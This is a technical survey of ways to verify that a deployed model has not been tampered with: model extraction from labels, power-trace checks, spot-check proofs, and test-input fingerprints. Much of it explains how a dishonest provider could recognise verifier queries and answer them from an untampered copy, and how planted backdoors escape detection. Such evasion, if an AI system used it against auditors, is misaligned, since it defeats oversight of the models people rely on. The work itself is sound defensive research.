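where Γ contains one number for each input value. The networks that Chen and his co-authors attack have a single output, and the label shows only whether f(x) is above zero.

The attacker first finds a point on the decision boundary, where f(x) = 0, by repeated halving, as AEVA does. From there, the attacker changes the first input value by s₁, which moves the point off the boundary, and then changes the i-th value by sᵢ until the point is back on it. The two effects cancel, so

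Γ₁s₁ + Γᵢsᵢ = 0.

For example, if s₁ is 0.1 and the second value has to rise by 0.05, Γ₂ must be −2 times Γ₁. Doing this for every input value gives all of Γ except its overall size.

One such formula mixes the weights of many neurons. But if only one neuron in the first layer is active, Γ is proportional to that neuron's weights, because the input can affect the output only through that neuron. The attacker finds a suitable boundary point for each first-layer neuron, then uses the recovered weights to work out the next layer in the same way. A network with n hidden neurons requires n + 1 suitable points. Since f(x) is zero at all of these points, the attacker can then solve for the biases.

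Labels don't show which neurons are active, so the attacker cannot tell which points are suitable. Chen and colleagues collect a large number of boundary points, try different combinations and discard copies that do not match the original's behaviour. This is why the cost rises so steeply. The number of queries is roughly proportional to

d₀ × 2ⁿ × log₂(1/ε),

where d₀ is the number of input values and ε is the precision of the boundary search. Each additional neuron doubles it. Computation grows faster still, roughly as n × 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers.

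The table gives results for networks with random weights. The copies agreed with the originals on all of a million random inputs.

| Input values | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 + 2 | 75 | 193,000 |
| 512 | 2 | 1,029 | 789,000 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 8,201 | 11.9 million |
| 25,120 | 4 | 100,489 | 107 million |

Each attack took at most several hours on one processor core. Chen and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But the parameter counts make the method look more scalable than it is, because almost all the parameters in the largest network connect a very long input to four neurons. With 64 neurons instead of four, the attack would need about 10²⁶ queries according to the query formula.

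Like the attack by Ito and colleagues, this one assumes a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and high-precision arithmetic (here 64-bit). In the experiments, the boundary search was precise to between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, whereas pixel values in an ordinary image file change in steps of about 0.004.

### Faster extraction

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that avoids trying every combination by looking for bends in the decision boundary. When a neuron switches on or off, the network's linear formula changes, so the boundary changes direction. The bends caused by one first-layer neuron all lie on a flat surface in the input space, and the orientation of that surface gives the neuron's weights up to an overall scale and sign. Once the first layer is known, the attacker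 can calculate its output for any input and look for the second layer's flat surfaces.

They claim that the work required grows polynomially with the number of neurons and layers. This assumes that the attacker can make every neuron switch, which may not be possible in deep networks because, as discussed earlier, some neurons are almost always active. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* offers a partial remedy called cross-layer extraction. An always active neuron behaves like a linear function, so the attacker can recover its effect from bends caused by neurons in the next layer. The copy is correct as long as the neuron stays active.

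Another obstacle was finding the sign of each neuron's weights, which determines the side of the flat surface on which the neuron is active. Carlini and his co-authors found the sign by following the decision boundary away from 100 to 1,000 bends, but for trained networks they simulated this step using the weights. Ito and colleagues replaced this step with a calculation that compares the directions of the boundary on the two sides of each bend. The calculation reuses bends the attacker has already found, so it needs no more queries. With 50 bends per neuron, it got 506 of 510 signs right in a network with five layers of 128 neurons.

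This calculation allowed the small trained networks described at the start of the report to be extracted from labels alone. They had 64 or 96 hidden neurons, compared with at most four in the table above. The result for the 128-neuron layers covers only the recovery of signs, not a complete extraction.

Other work reduces the computation or the assumptions that extraction requires. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* sorts bends by neuron more quickly, which makes extraction several orders of magnitude faster. It also extends extraction to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) address attackers who don't know the architecture.

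### Would extraction help a verifier?

Extraction is currently of no practical use for verifying a large model. Even with full-size MNIST images and ten classes, the trained networks that Ito et al. extracted would have about 14,000 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth of VGG16's 138 million. The largest network in the table has only four hidden neurons, yet the 107 million queries for it would cost $107,000 at a dollar per thousand. An owner can check for tampering far more cheaply with fingerprints.

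Even a very good copy of a model may leave out the backdoor a verifier is looking for. The method of Ito and colleagues recovers all neurons except those that are never, or almost never, active. A neuron that responds only to a secret trigger would be one of these. Ito and colleagues also measure success by agreement on random inputs drawn from a normal distribution, which is weak evidence of agreement on rare inputs or even on photographs.

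A more efficient method could not copy a signature backdoor either, because its queries would still be very unlikely to contain a valid signature. "In principle" therefore applies only when the verifier has unlimited computing power or can activate every part of the network.

Extraction weakens the confidentiality argument for withholding weights, at least for small networks. A provider that returns labels for arbitrary high-precision inputs may already be revealing the weights to anyone willing to pay for the queries.

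### Measuring a device's power consumption

A verifier who has the device running the model can collect evidence besides the model's output. Paul and Zuzak's method, Michscan, measures how much power a small processor uses while it classifies a fixed test input. Changing a weight changes the numbers the processor handles, which slightly changes the current it draws.

The user first records 500 measurements, called traces, of the device running the model in a trusted state. A filter removes most of the noise. Michscan then chooses one trace at random as a template and calculates how closely each of the other 499 matches it. During later checks, the user records a few new traces with the same input and compares them with the template. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, estimates how likely the new match scores are to have the same median as the trusted ones.

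Paul and Zuzak tested four small networks on one type of microcontroller. For each network they made 100 versions with a backdoor, 100 fine-tuned on wrongly labelled data and 100 with four altered parameters in the last layer. With five traces per check, Michscan detected all 1,200 altered versions and raised no alarm in 400 checks of unmodified networks. In a separate test it detected all 100 single-bit changes in an early layer. Few label tests could be that sensitive, because many single-bit changes don't change any tested label.

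The claimed false-positive rate is less convincing. Paul and Zuzak set the alarm threshold at a probability of 10⁻⁵. If that probability were accurate, false alarms would be extremely rare however many traces the user recorded. But with three traces, Michscan wrongly flagged between 26% and 77% of checks on unmodified networks. They say the statistical test needs at least five measurements, but a valid test with too few measurements should miss changes rather than raise false alarms. The 400 correct results with five traces support a false-positive rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence, which is useful but much weaker than one in 100,000.

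Michscan needs no weights, labels or cooperation from the owner. But the user must have physical access to the device and record a new template for each one, and again after every approved update. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which may be a failing component or a change in temperature. Because the template is recorded from the model as delivered, any backdoor the vendor planted before then becomes part of the trusted state. Cloud customers can't use the method unless the provider installs suitable sensors and shares their readings, which the customers must also trust.

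### Letting the owner do most of the work

An owner can also provide evidence about a model's average behaviour without revealing its weights. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies protocols in which the owner evaluates the model on many inputs and an auditor who does not trust the owner checks a few of the results. Evaluating the model means running it on an input and judging the answer, and the judging may require an expert.

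The protocol should accept a claim that is within ε_c of the true average and reject one that is off by more than ε_f. The auditor must be able to detect the gap between them, g = ε_f − ε_c. Without help, an auditor needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, as in Hoeffding's formula. With these protocols, the owner performs about 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only about 1/g.

Suppose an owner claims 95% accuracy on an agreed set of inputs, but the true figure is 90%. The owner submits a result for every input, and at least 5% of these results must be false to support the claim. If the auditor then evaluates 59 inputs chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false result is at least 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Catching an exaggeration of one percentage point with the same probability takes 299 checks. That is about five times as many checks for an exaggeration one-fifth as large,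 whereas estimating accuracy five times as precisely from a random sample would take about 25 times as many. The owner must submit its results before learning which inputs the auditor will check.

The full protocols also account for sampling error and reduce the amount of data the two parties exchange. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can lower the number of evaluations by more than a constant factor.

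How much work the auditor saves depends heavily on how the parties obtain the inputs. In the gray-box version, a public program generates them from random numbers. Both parties can then create any input they need, so the auditor generates only about 1/g of them. The random numbers can come from a lottery drawn after the owner has fixed the model, which lets several auditors check the same set of results. If the inputs have to come from a real population, the auditor saves only on evaluations. It must still collect about 1/g² inputs, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the owner can avoid this.

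A certificate based on generated inputs covers only those inputs. If the generator and the real population differ by at most τ in the probability they give to any event, an overall error rate can differ by at most τ. For a group that makes up a share β of the generated inputs, the bound is much looser,

2τ/(β − τ).

With τ = 0.02 and β = 0.10, the overall rate is accurate to within two percentage points, but the group's rate could be wrong by as much as 50 points. The protocols don't measure τ, so the auditor needs separate evidence that the generator is realistic.

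The auditor also has to allow for honest disagreement between its experts and the owner's. If they disagree about 2% of yes-or-no answers and the gap g is 0.05, the main factor in the auditor's workload rises from 1/g = 20 to g/(g − 0.04)² = 500. The protocol stops working once the disagreement rate reaches half the gap.

The method suits accuracy, fairness and rates of harmful answers because each is an average or a comparison of a few averages. An accuracy claim requires one average, and a common fairness measure that compares approval rates between two groups requires four. A backdoor with a rare trigger hardly affects any average, so these proofs cannot rule out such a backdoor.

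They also assume that the owner fixed the model before learning the inputs, and that the auditor's own evaluations use that model. An owner who sends false results and then gives the auditor the same false labels would pass every spot check. Publishing a hash in advance would commit the owner to one model file, but the owner would still have to show that this model is answering the auditor's queries.

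## Can the provider tell test queries from ordinary ones?

A label is evidence about the deployed model only if that model produced it. A dishonest provider may use a copy of the original model to answer queries it suspects are tests. The verifier then gets every label it expects, however sensitive its fingerprints are.

Researchers disagree about the value of fingerprints mainly because they disagree about whether a provider can tell them from ordinary queries. IBSF, PublicCheck and similar methods rely on good fingerprints passing as ordinary queries. If they do, a few labels are enough to expose a changed model. Hoque and colleagues argue that a fingerprint's sensitivity makes it easier to detect, so the verifier can do better with ordinary inputs.

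The dispute concerns only attackers who handle the queries themselves. Fingerprints keep their full advantage against an intruder who only swaps a stored file.

A changed label counts against the provider whether or not it can recognise tests, but matching labels are less reassuring if it may be able to. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that the provider has altered the model, and five SDBF fingerprints all return the expected labels. At SDBF's average flip rate, an altered model would pass this test about 3% of the time, so the probability of tampering falls to 0.4%. If one in five dishonest providers can recognise every fingerprint, the probability falls only to 2.5%, and adding more fingerprints cannot bring it below 2.2%.

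### What each method assumes about secrecy

Most work on fingerprints assumes the provider may know how the method works. The verifier keeps only the fingerprints secret, until it sends them. The methods differ in who holds the fingerprints, what happens if some leak, and why the provider is expected to mistake them for ordinary inputs.

SSF has the simplest arrangement, in which the customer makes, keeps and sends the fingerprints. He et al. require the fingerprints to be hard to spot, so they limit how far each one may differ from a natural image. This protects against a person looking at the images, but less well against software, which can detect differences that people miss.

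With IBSF, a trusted third party hands out the fingerprints. Bai and colleagues assume that the provider may try to detect them and may get some from accomplices or by running IBSF itself.

*PublicCheck* relies most heavily on public distribution. Any customer can buy a small set of fingerprints from a trusted server, which issues each set to one user for a limited time. If fingerprints were reused, a provider could store the right answer to one and return it when the same image came back. The server therefore needs a very large supply, which is one reason *PublicCheck* emphasizes making fingerprints quickly. The price is meant to limit how many the provider can collect, although a large cloud company could easily afford thousands.

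MiSentry relies on the entropy restriction described earlier to make its fingerprints look ordinary. According to Hoque and his co-authors, SDBF's developers also considered leaks and whether the outputs looked natural.

Leaked fingerprints do limited damage as long as the provider can't recognise the rest. If it knows the right labels for half of a pool, a verifier that draws from the pool at random needs about twice as many queries, because half of them reveal nothing. If the provider can recognise 96% of the fingerprints it has never seen, the verifier needs about 25 times as many. The verifier therefore has to protect whatever its fingerprints have in common, as well as the individual images.

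### A test with 1,000 leaked fingerprints

Bai and colleagues tested what happens when many IBSF fingerprints leak. They made 1,000 extra fingerprints for a CIFAR-10 classifier and gave them to a simulated attacker, who altered the model while training it to keep its original labels on all 1,000. The attacker planted a backdoor in one version of the test and damaged the model's answers for individual samples in the other. The researchers ran both versions with fingerprints at two-way and six-way ties.

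By the end of training, the leaked fingerprints no longer detected the change, but the detection rate of a single unseen fingerprint fell by only about 10%. If that rate fell from 60% to 54%, for example, six independent fingerprints would still give 99% confidence of detecting a change.

Bai and his co-authors conclude that attackers who hold the decision boundary in place at 1,000 points are ineffective against IBSF. They attribute this to the variety of the starting images. Fingerprints made from different photographs lie near different parts of the boundary, so the boundary can still move elsewhere.

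That conclusion holds for an attacker with one model, which has to give everyone the same answer to the same image. A provider with a copy of the original model doesn't need to train anything to preserve the old labels. It only needs to decide which model should answer each query, and the experiment did not test whether it could do this for fingerprints it had never seen. The evidence also comes from one dataset, one small network and two kinds of tampering.

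*PublicCheck* describes a similar test in which the attacker compressed the model and trained it on up to 2,000 leaked fingerprints per class. The altered model passed fewer than 2% of new PublicCheck fingerprints. When the attacker instead used 1,000 SSF fingerprints per class, the altered model passed more than 80% of SSF's fingerprints. SSF's inputs therefore seem to share a pattern that a model can learn, which makes leaks much more damaging.

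### Why sensitive inputs cannot look entirely ordinary

Hoque and colleagues prove that fingerprints which flip more often than ordinary inputs must also differ from them as a group. Let s(x) be the chance that input x changes label when someone tampers with the model, averaged over the kinds of tampering that concern the verifier. Let F(x) be the probability of drawing x as a fingerprint, and G(x) the probability of drawing it as an ordinary input. The difference between the two average flip rates is

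Δ = Σ s(x)(F(x) − G(x)).

Let A be the set of inputs that are more common among fingerprints than among ordinary inputs. Inputs outside A add nothing to the sum or reduce it. Each input in A adds at most F(x) − G(x), because s(x) is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Therefore

Δ ≤ F(A) − G(A),

where F(A) and G(A) are the shares of fingerprints and ordinary inputs that fall in A. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs.

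Now imagine an ideal observer who calls an input a fingerprint whenever it belongs to A. This observer is right about a share F(A) of the fingerprints and a share 1 − G(A) of the ordinary inputs. The average of those two shares is the balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing. Here it equals

(1 + F(A) − G(A))/2 ≥ (1 + Δ)/2.

For SDBF, the average flip rates were 49.4% for fingerprints and 7.1% for ordinary inputs, so Δ is 0.423. The best possible balanced accuracy is then at least 1.423/2, or about 71%. The same calculation gives 69% for IBSF, 61% for PublicCheck, 57% for MiSentry and 53% for SSF. The theorem also applies to each kind of tampering separately. For backdoors alone, Δ for SDBF is 0.730, which raises the minimum to 86%.

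A provider that recognized fingerprints with a balanced accuracy of 71% would not defeat SDBF. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, it would miss 29% of SDBF's fingerprints. If a fingerprint's chance of being recognized were independent of whether its label changes, about 14% of all the fingerprints sent would still return a changed label, compared with 5% of ordinary inputs.

The bound also limits the difference between the flip rates but not their ratio, and the ratio matters more for subtle changes. Ordinary inputs flip only 0.24% of the time when someone lightly retrains the last layer. Fingerprints that flip ten percentage points more often would cut the queries needed for a 95% chance of a flip from about 1,250 to 28. That gap alone would guarantee an observer a balanced accuracy of only 55% in telling them from ordinary inputs. The same fingerprints would probably flip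 much more often if someone added a backdoor, and that larger gap would make them easier to recognise. Even so, the theorem doesn't rule out fingerprints that are both useful and hard to recognise.

### Two conflicting sets of results

*PublicCheck* reports that its fingerprints are indistinguishable from ordinary images. A classifier trained on ordinary images and up to 2,000 leaked examples per class did no better than guessing. But Hoque and colleagues found that a provider who knew the method recognised 98.1% of PublicCheck's fingerprints and wrongly flagged only 1.0% of ordinary inputs.

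The theorem helps explain the conflict. In PublicCheck's own tests, one fingerprint exposed an altered MNIST or CIFAR-10 model 59% of the time on average, while random ordinary images did so 10% to 20% of the time. The gap is at least 39 percentage points, so by the theorem the best possible balanced accuracy is at least about 70%. The fingerprints were therefore distinguishable from ordinary images, and the classifier must have missed the difference.

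Another result in the same paper conflicts with the claim. One detector could catch 90% of the fingerprints while wrongly flagging roughly half of the ordinary images, which is also a balanced accuracy of 70%. But cheating this way would be expensive, because the provider would have to answer half of its users' queries from the original model.

Hoque and his co-authors adapted released code and used other networks, and the quality of the images depends on how well the autoencoder works, so other versions of PublicCheck may be harder to recognise than theirs. However, their success shows that recognition is possible, and a failed attempt would not show that it is impossible.

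### What filtering costs the verifier

Suppose the provider recognises a share d of the fingerprints and answers them from the original model. If S is the fingerprints' usual flip rate, and recognition is independent of flipping, the verifier sees a changed label with probability

p = (1 − d)S.

Hoque and colleagues measured how often a provider can recognise test queries when it knows which method the verifier uses. The table gives the share of inputs recognised, the flip rate that remains, and the number of queries needed for a 95% chance of seeing one flip or ten. The values in the one-flip columns come from applying the usual query formula to the rates Hoque and colleagues measured.

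| Test inputs | Recognised | Flip rate after filtering | One flip, before filtering | One flip, after filtering | Ten flips, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 1.20% | 7.01% | 41 | 42 | 221 |
| MiSentry | 96.07% | 0.61% | 13 | 493 | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 98.11% | 0.38% | 9 | 778 | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 99.89% | 0.016% | 5 | about 18,400 | about 96,400 |
| SSF | 99.78% | 0.010% | 22 | about 28,900 | about 151,400 |
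| SDBF | 100% | at most 0.002% | 5 | at least 135,000 | at least 708,000 |

Filtering removes the advantage that all five methods have over ordinary inputs. SDBF needs about an eighth as many queries as ordinary inputs before filtering, but thousands of times as many after it. MiSentry does best after filtering, but still needs nearly twelve times as many.

The unrecognised fingerprints were also less useful than average. About 15% of the answers to unrecognised MiSentry fingerprints showed a changed label, compared with 21% for all MiSentry fingerprints, so the formula above slightly underestimates the damage.

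The figure of 708,000 for SDBF is uncertain because it assumes that the answers behind it were independent. Hoque and his co-authors saw no flips in 135,000 answers and calculated an upper limit on the flip rate from that total. But the answers came from 4,500 fingerprints, each sent to 30 altered models, and a provider that recognises an image will probably recognise it whichever altered model it is running. If the sample size is therefore taken as 4,500, up to 0.07% of SDBF's fingerprints could escape recognition. About half of those would flip, which lowers the minimum for ten flips to roughly 48,000 queries. The IBSF result has a similar weakness because only five of its fingerprints escaped. Even after these corrections, both methods need far more queries than the 221 needed with ordinary inputs.

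Ordinary inputs are an imperfect replacement for fingerprints, because the model's top-1 predictions on ordinary inputs rarely change after subtle modifications, such as lightly retraining the last layer. Filtering out fingerprints therefore most weakens the detection of subtle changes, for which fingerprints had been most useful.

The experiments also did not cover query timing or account history. Ordinary inputs protect the verifier only if they arrive the way other users' queries do. If an account sends a batch of hundreds and does nothing else, the provider may recognize the batch as a test.

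### When fingerprints keep their advantage

Fingerprints still beat ordinary inputs when the provider recognises some of them, as long as (1 − d)S is above about 7%. By this measure, SDBF keeps its advantage until the provider recognises 86% of its fingerprints. The limit is 85% for IBSF, 76% for PublicCheck, 66% for MiSentry and 46% for SSF.

A provider that had examples from all five methods, but didn't know which one the verifier was using, still exceeded all these limits. It recognised 91% of MiSentry's fingerprints and at least 98% of the others'. When Hoque and colleagues withheld all examples of the method under test, the provider still recognised at least 98% of fingerprints from IBSF, SDBF and SSF. The share fell to 54% for PublicCheck, well below its limit, and to 66% for MiSentry, almost exactly at its limit.

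The provider was least effective when it had prepared only for MiSentry but faced PublicCheck. It recognised about a quarter of the fingerprints, and 22.8% of all fingerprints sent still returned a changed label. The verifier needed 66 queries instead of 221 to get ten changed labels, and 12 instead of 42 to get one.

A verifier could therefore gain by using a method that the provider has never seen. But the method must then stay secret, which is a stronger assumption than most fingerprint developers make. Keeping it secret is difficult if fingerprints are distributed publicly, because every customer who buys one receives an example of the method. Hoque and his co-authors also expect that better detectors might recognise more fingerprints from unfamiliar methods.

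All of these results come from image classifiers and five published methods. They don't show that a provider could recognise every sensitive input, or that the same would happen with text or sound.

The SSF results suggest much of the problem may be avoidable. SSF's average flip rate was only 5.9 percentage points above that of ordinary inputs. That difference alone guarantees the provider a balanced accuracy of only 53%, but the provider reached 99.8%. Most of what gave SSF away must have come from how it makes its images, and Hoque and his co-authors reach the same conclusion about much of the signal their detectors use. A method that left fewer traces might be much harder to recognise without losing sensitivity.

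### Less recognisable fingerprints

Hoque and colleagues first tried to make MiSentry's fingerprints harder to recognise by narrowing the range of output entropy that MiSentry allows. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the full entropy range of ordinary images allowed, the provider recognised 95.0% of the fingerprints and the flip rate was 26.8%. When the researchers allowed only the middle fifth of that range, recognition fell to 72.4% and the flip rate to 17.6%.

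By the formula for p, the share of fingerprints that reveal tampering would rise from 1.3% to 4.9%, a large improvement for the verifier. Hoque and his co-authors rightly say the experiment shows a loss of sensitivity, but the gain in concealment is larger. The experiment did not test whether an even narrower range would do better.

They then designed MAZE (Manifold-Anchored, Zoo-sensitive fingerprints). It makes fingerprints much as MiSentry does, using altered copies of the model, but adds two restrictions. The network's internal activations must stay close to those for ordinary images, and the margin between the top two classes must be above the 10th percentile for ordinary images.

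When the provider knew the method, it recognised 60.5% of MAZE's fingerprints, compared with 96% or more for the other five methods. But MAZE failed to modify 1,178 of the 4,500 images within its restrictions and returned them unchanged. Without those images, the provider recognised 76.4%. The share of modified images it recognised ranged from 57% to almost 100%, depending on the classifier.

In exchange, MAZE lost nearly all of its sensitivity. Its modified images had an average flip rate of 7.19%, compared with 7.10% for ordinary inputs. Ten flips took 216 queries, only five fewer than with ordinary inputs, assuming the provider recognises none of the MAZE fingerprints. If it recognises 76.4% of them, the flip rate falls to about 1.7% and the verifier needs roughly 175 queries for one flip instead of 42, so sending the original photographs would work better.

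This is weak evidence that queries cannot be both concealed and sensitive. MAZE rejects images with small margins, which are the ones most likely to flip, so a flip rate close to that of ordinary inputs is unsurprising. The theorem would allow a higher average flip rate, up to 17%, even if an observer could not exceed 55% balanced accuracy.

Testers can also select sensitive images without modifying them. Rane's low-margin photographs, described earlier, flipped about five times as often as random ones. Such images contain no traces of modification, but the flip rates differ by about 20 percentage points, so a provider that flags images whose predictions flip can still distinguish the two groups with a balanced accuracy of at least 60%.

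Selected images also make it more expensive for the provider to recognize tests. Suppose the verifier draws its tests at random from the most sensitive tenth of ordinary inputs. To catch every test, the provider must also flag the tenth of its users' queries that look the same, and answer those with the original model. A provider that uses a compressed model to save money might accept losing a tenth of the saving. Hoque and colleagues did not test this approach.

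### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing tests are weak in the same way, because one team controls both the fingerprints and the attacks on them. *PublicCheck* reports attacks chosen by the people who designed the fingerprints, and Hoque and colleagues wrote their own versions of two of the methods they defeated. A convincing experiment would have one team design the fingerprints and another play the provider, while an independent party prepares the altered models and counts the flips.

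The provider's team should know the method and be able to make its own examples, but it should finalize its filter before the verifier's team draws the test inputs. The independent party should mix the tests into realistic traffic and limit the share of ordinary queries that the provider may answer with the original model, perhaps to 1%. Without a limit, the provider could pass every test by using the original model for every query, which would not be cheating. Both teams should then revise their methods over several rounds.

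Experiments should compare the fingerprints' flip rate after filtering with the rates for random ordinary inputs and selected low-margin ones, separately for each kind of tampering. Each test input should be different, so that one fingerprint that happens to flip isn't counted 30 times. If fingerprints flipped 14% of the time after filtering and ordinary inputs 7%, testing about 300 of each would detect the difference in four out of five experiments on a given altered model.

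A short test could still expose dishonest providers if fingerprints kept this advantage against a well-informed one. If fingerprints repeatedly lost it, owners who distrust the provider should plan to use hundreds or thousands of ordinary inputs, and keep fingerprints for cases where the provider itself is honest.

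## Does a changed label prove a changed model?

Le Merrer and Trédan argue that false alarms cannot occur if the original model is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same input the same label. They define an attack as any change that neither the model's creator nor its operator made. A changed label therefore proves tampering only if nothing except the weights can alter the label and nobody approved a change to the weights. Either condition can fail in a running service.

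### Why one model can give two labels

Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of a sum can affect its total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A neural network adds up long lists of products, and graphics processors split these sums among parallel threads. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026), a study of text classifiers, explains that a serving system splits them according to the shape of the batch, the group of queries it processes together. One user's scores can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

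A different processor can also change the order of the additions. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes cases in which the same model gives the same input different class labels solely because of the hardware.

The size of the error depends on the number format. One rounding step changes a number by at most about 0.000006% in 32-bit format, 0.05% in FP16 and 0.4% in BF16, the last two being 16-bit formats common in language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of four language models on five sets of problems. The standard deviation of the top token's probability between runs averaged 0.0037 with BF16 and 0.0005 with FP16.

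Such small shifts change a label only when the top two scores are nearly equal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) says the same of language models, where rounding usually leaves the most likely token first but can swap two that are almost tied. Measurements in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) fit this explanation. Across thousands of answers from OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds, differences were rare and concentrated at a few token positions.

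Fingerprints are more prone to false alarms than ordinary inputs because they lie close to the decision boundary. Suppose harmless rounding typically shifts the gap between the top two scores by 0.001, and tampering shifts it by 0.02. By the flip formula given earlier, a fingerprint at an exact tie flips half the time in both cases. At a gap of 0.004, tampering still flips it 42% of the time, but rounding does so only about three times in 100,000. A small margin therefore removes nearly all the false flips and keeps most of those caused by tampering. If tampering shifts the gap by only 0.002, however, the same fingerprint flips just 2.3% of the time, so the margin removes most of the flips from tampering too.

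The owner can also run each fingerprint on several processors and in batches of different sizes, and discard any whose label varies. Providers can remove much of the variation too. According to *DiFR* (2025), software whose results do not depend on the batch gives identical outputs if the model, program and device stay the same. The verifier can then require an exact match. But many services mix processors and programs, so the verifier has to tolerate the small differences this causes.

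### Changes outside the weights, and changes somebody approved

A fingerprint may change before the model receives it. Saving it as an ordinary image file rounds each pixel value to one of 256 levels, and the service may then resize or compress the image. Any of these steps can move the fingerprint across the model's decision boundary and change its label. The owner should therefore record the label after applying the same steps.

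Language-model providers similarly wrap each message in a template, fixed text that marks where the user's words begin and end. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists templates among the likely reasons identical open-weight models perform differently across providers.

Some services add randomness deliberately. Randomized smoothing adds noise to copies of each image, and most chatbots choose their words partly at random. If repeating the query brings back the old label, the service is probably random or the top two labels are nearly tied for that input, although a provider that sends some queries to a substitute model would produce the same pattern.

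Approved updates are harder to handle because the model has changed. *Same Text, Different Prediction* uses the term prediction churn for the share of examples that two successively trained models label differently. An update with 3% churn changes as many labels as tampering with a 3% flip rate. Rane's conversions of ResNet-50, described earlier, would have changed the same labels whether the owner had ordered them or the host had made them secretly to save money.

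The owner can solve this problem by recording a set of labels for each approved version and raising an alarm only if the answers match none of the recorded sets. The owner should remove retired versions from the list, or a dishonest host could return to one with a known flaw. An ordinary user often has no such list. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that providers sometimes change their services without telling users. A user can compare today's answers with last month's, but cannot tell from a difference whether anyone approved the change.

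### How many changed labels should raise an alarm?

Suppose harmless differences flip 1% of test labels. A verifier who sends ten independent queries and raises an alarm at the first changed label will accuse an honest provider with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If the verifier waits for two changed labels, the probability falls to

1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.4%.

With one test a day, the first rule would produce about 35 false alarms a year, and the second would produce one or two. But the stricter rule misses more tampering, as the table shows for ten queries.

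| Flip rate | Alarm after one flip | Alarm after two flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged model) | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 7% | 51.6% | 15.2% |
| 20% | 89.3% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The stricter rule has almost no downside with fingerprints that flip half the time, such as SDBF's when the provider does not filter them. The downside is large with ordinary inputs, which flipped about 7% of the time in the comparison by Hoque and colleagues.

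Sending more queries under the same two-flip rule does not solve this. At a flip rate of 7%, the verifier needs 92 queries to detect tampering 99% of the time, but an unchanged model then sets off the alarm 23.5% of the time. The threshold has to rise with the number of queries. With 150 queries and a threshold of six flips, the verifier detects tampering 95.5% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Without false flips, 42 queries and a threshold of one would give about the same detection rate.

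Fingerprints may need a higher alarm threshold than ordinary inputs. If harmless differences change each fingerprint's label 5% of the time, a ten-query test that raises an alarm at two changed labels will raise a false alarm 8.6% of the time. Requiring three changed labels reduces this to 1.2%, and the test still has a 94.5% chance of detecting a model change that flips the labels of half the fingerprints.

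These calculations assume that false flips are independent. That may be reasonable when the flips come from changing batches, but not when the provider moves the model to a new processor or starts compressing images. Either change affects every query in the test and may flip several labels at once. No threshold reliably separates such a change from tampering, so the verifier should ask the provider what changed before treating several flips as proof.

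### From labels to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The nearest equivalent of a top-1 label is the most likely next token. Llama 3, a family of open-weight models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each step resembles classification with that many classes.

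One query can return hundreds of tokens, each a chance to notice a change. But each token depends on those before it, so after the first difference the model is continuing a different text, and later differences add little evidence. A longer answer is also more likely to cause a false alarm. If rounding has a 0.1% chance of changing each token, two 500-token answers from the same model match completely only 61% of the time.

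In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested exact matching on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and compared answers from various services with those from their own copies. The answers to 100 prompts never matched, so an auditor who required exact matches would have accused every service of changing the model.

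Most services also sample, picking each token at random according to its probability. If the top token has a probability of 0.6, an unchanged model returns something else 40% of the time. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and services often limit the choice to the K most likely tokens (top-K sampling). When a service samples, a verifier can look for tokens that the original model should never produce, or collect many answers and compare their frequencies.

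### Looking for impossible tokens

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looks for tokens the original model should not produce. The owner, who has white-box access to the original, makes a set of fingerprint prompts and records the 50 most likely tokens at a chosen position in each answer, by default the first. The verifier sends one of these prompts and raises an alarm if the token returned at that position is not among the 50. The test needs only the provider's text output and the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

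Like SSF, ESF looks for inputs whose outputs react strongly to changes in the weights. Computing this sensitivity for every layer of a large model is slow. Bai and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions on the network, inputs that are sensitive to one layer's weights tend to be sensitive to the other layers' weights too. The gradient for the last layer grows with the magnitude of the activation vector entering it, so ESF adjusts the prompt to increase that magnitude. This took 71.5% less time on average than optimizing the full gradient. To cover different kinds of change, ESF combines prompts whose activations are far apart.

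The experiments covered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of tampering: fine-tuning, backdoors and compression. One fingerprint detected between 43.4% and 100% of changes, depending on the model and the tampering. The hardest change to detect with one fingerprint was 8-bit compression of a 7-billion-parameter model. Five fingerprints detected at least 99.2% of changes.

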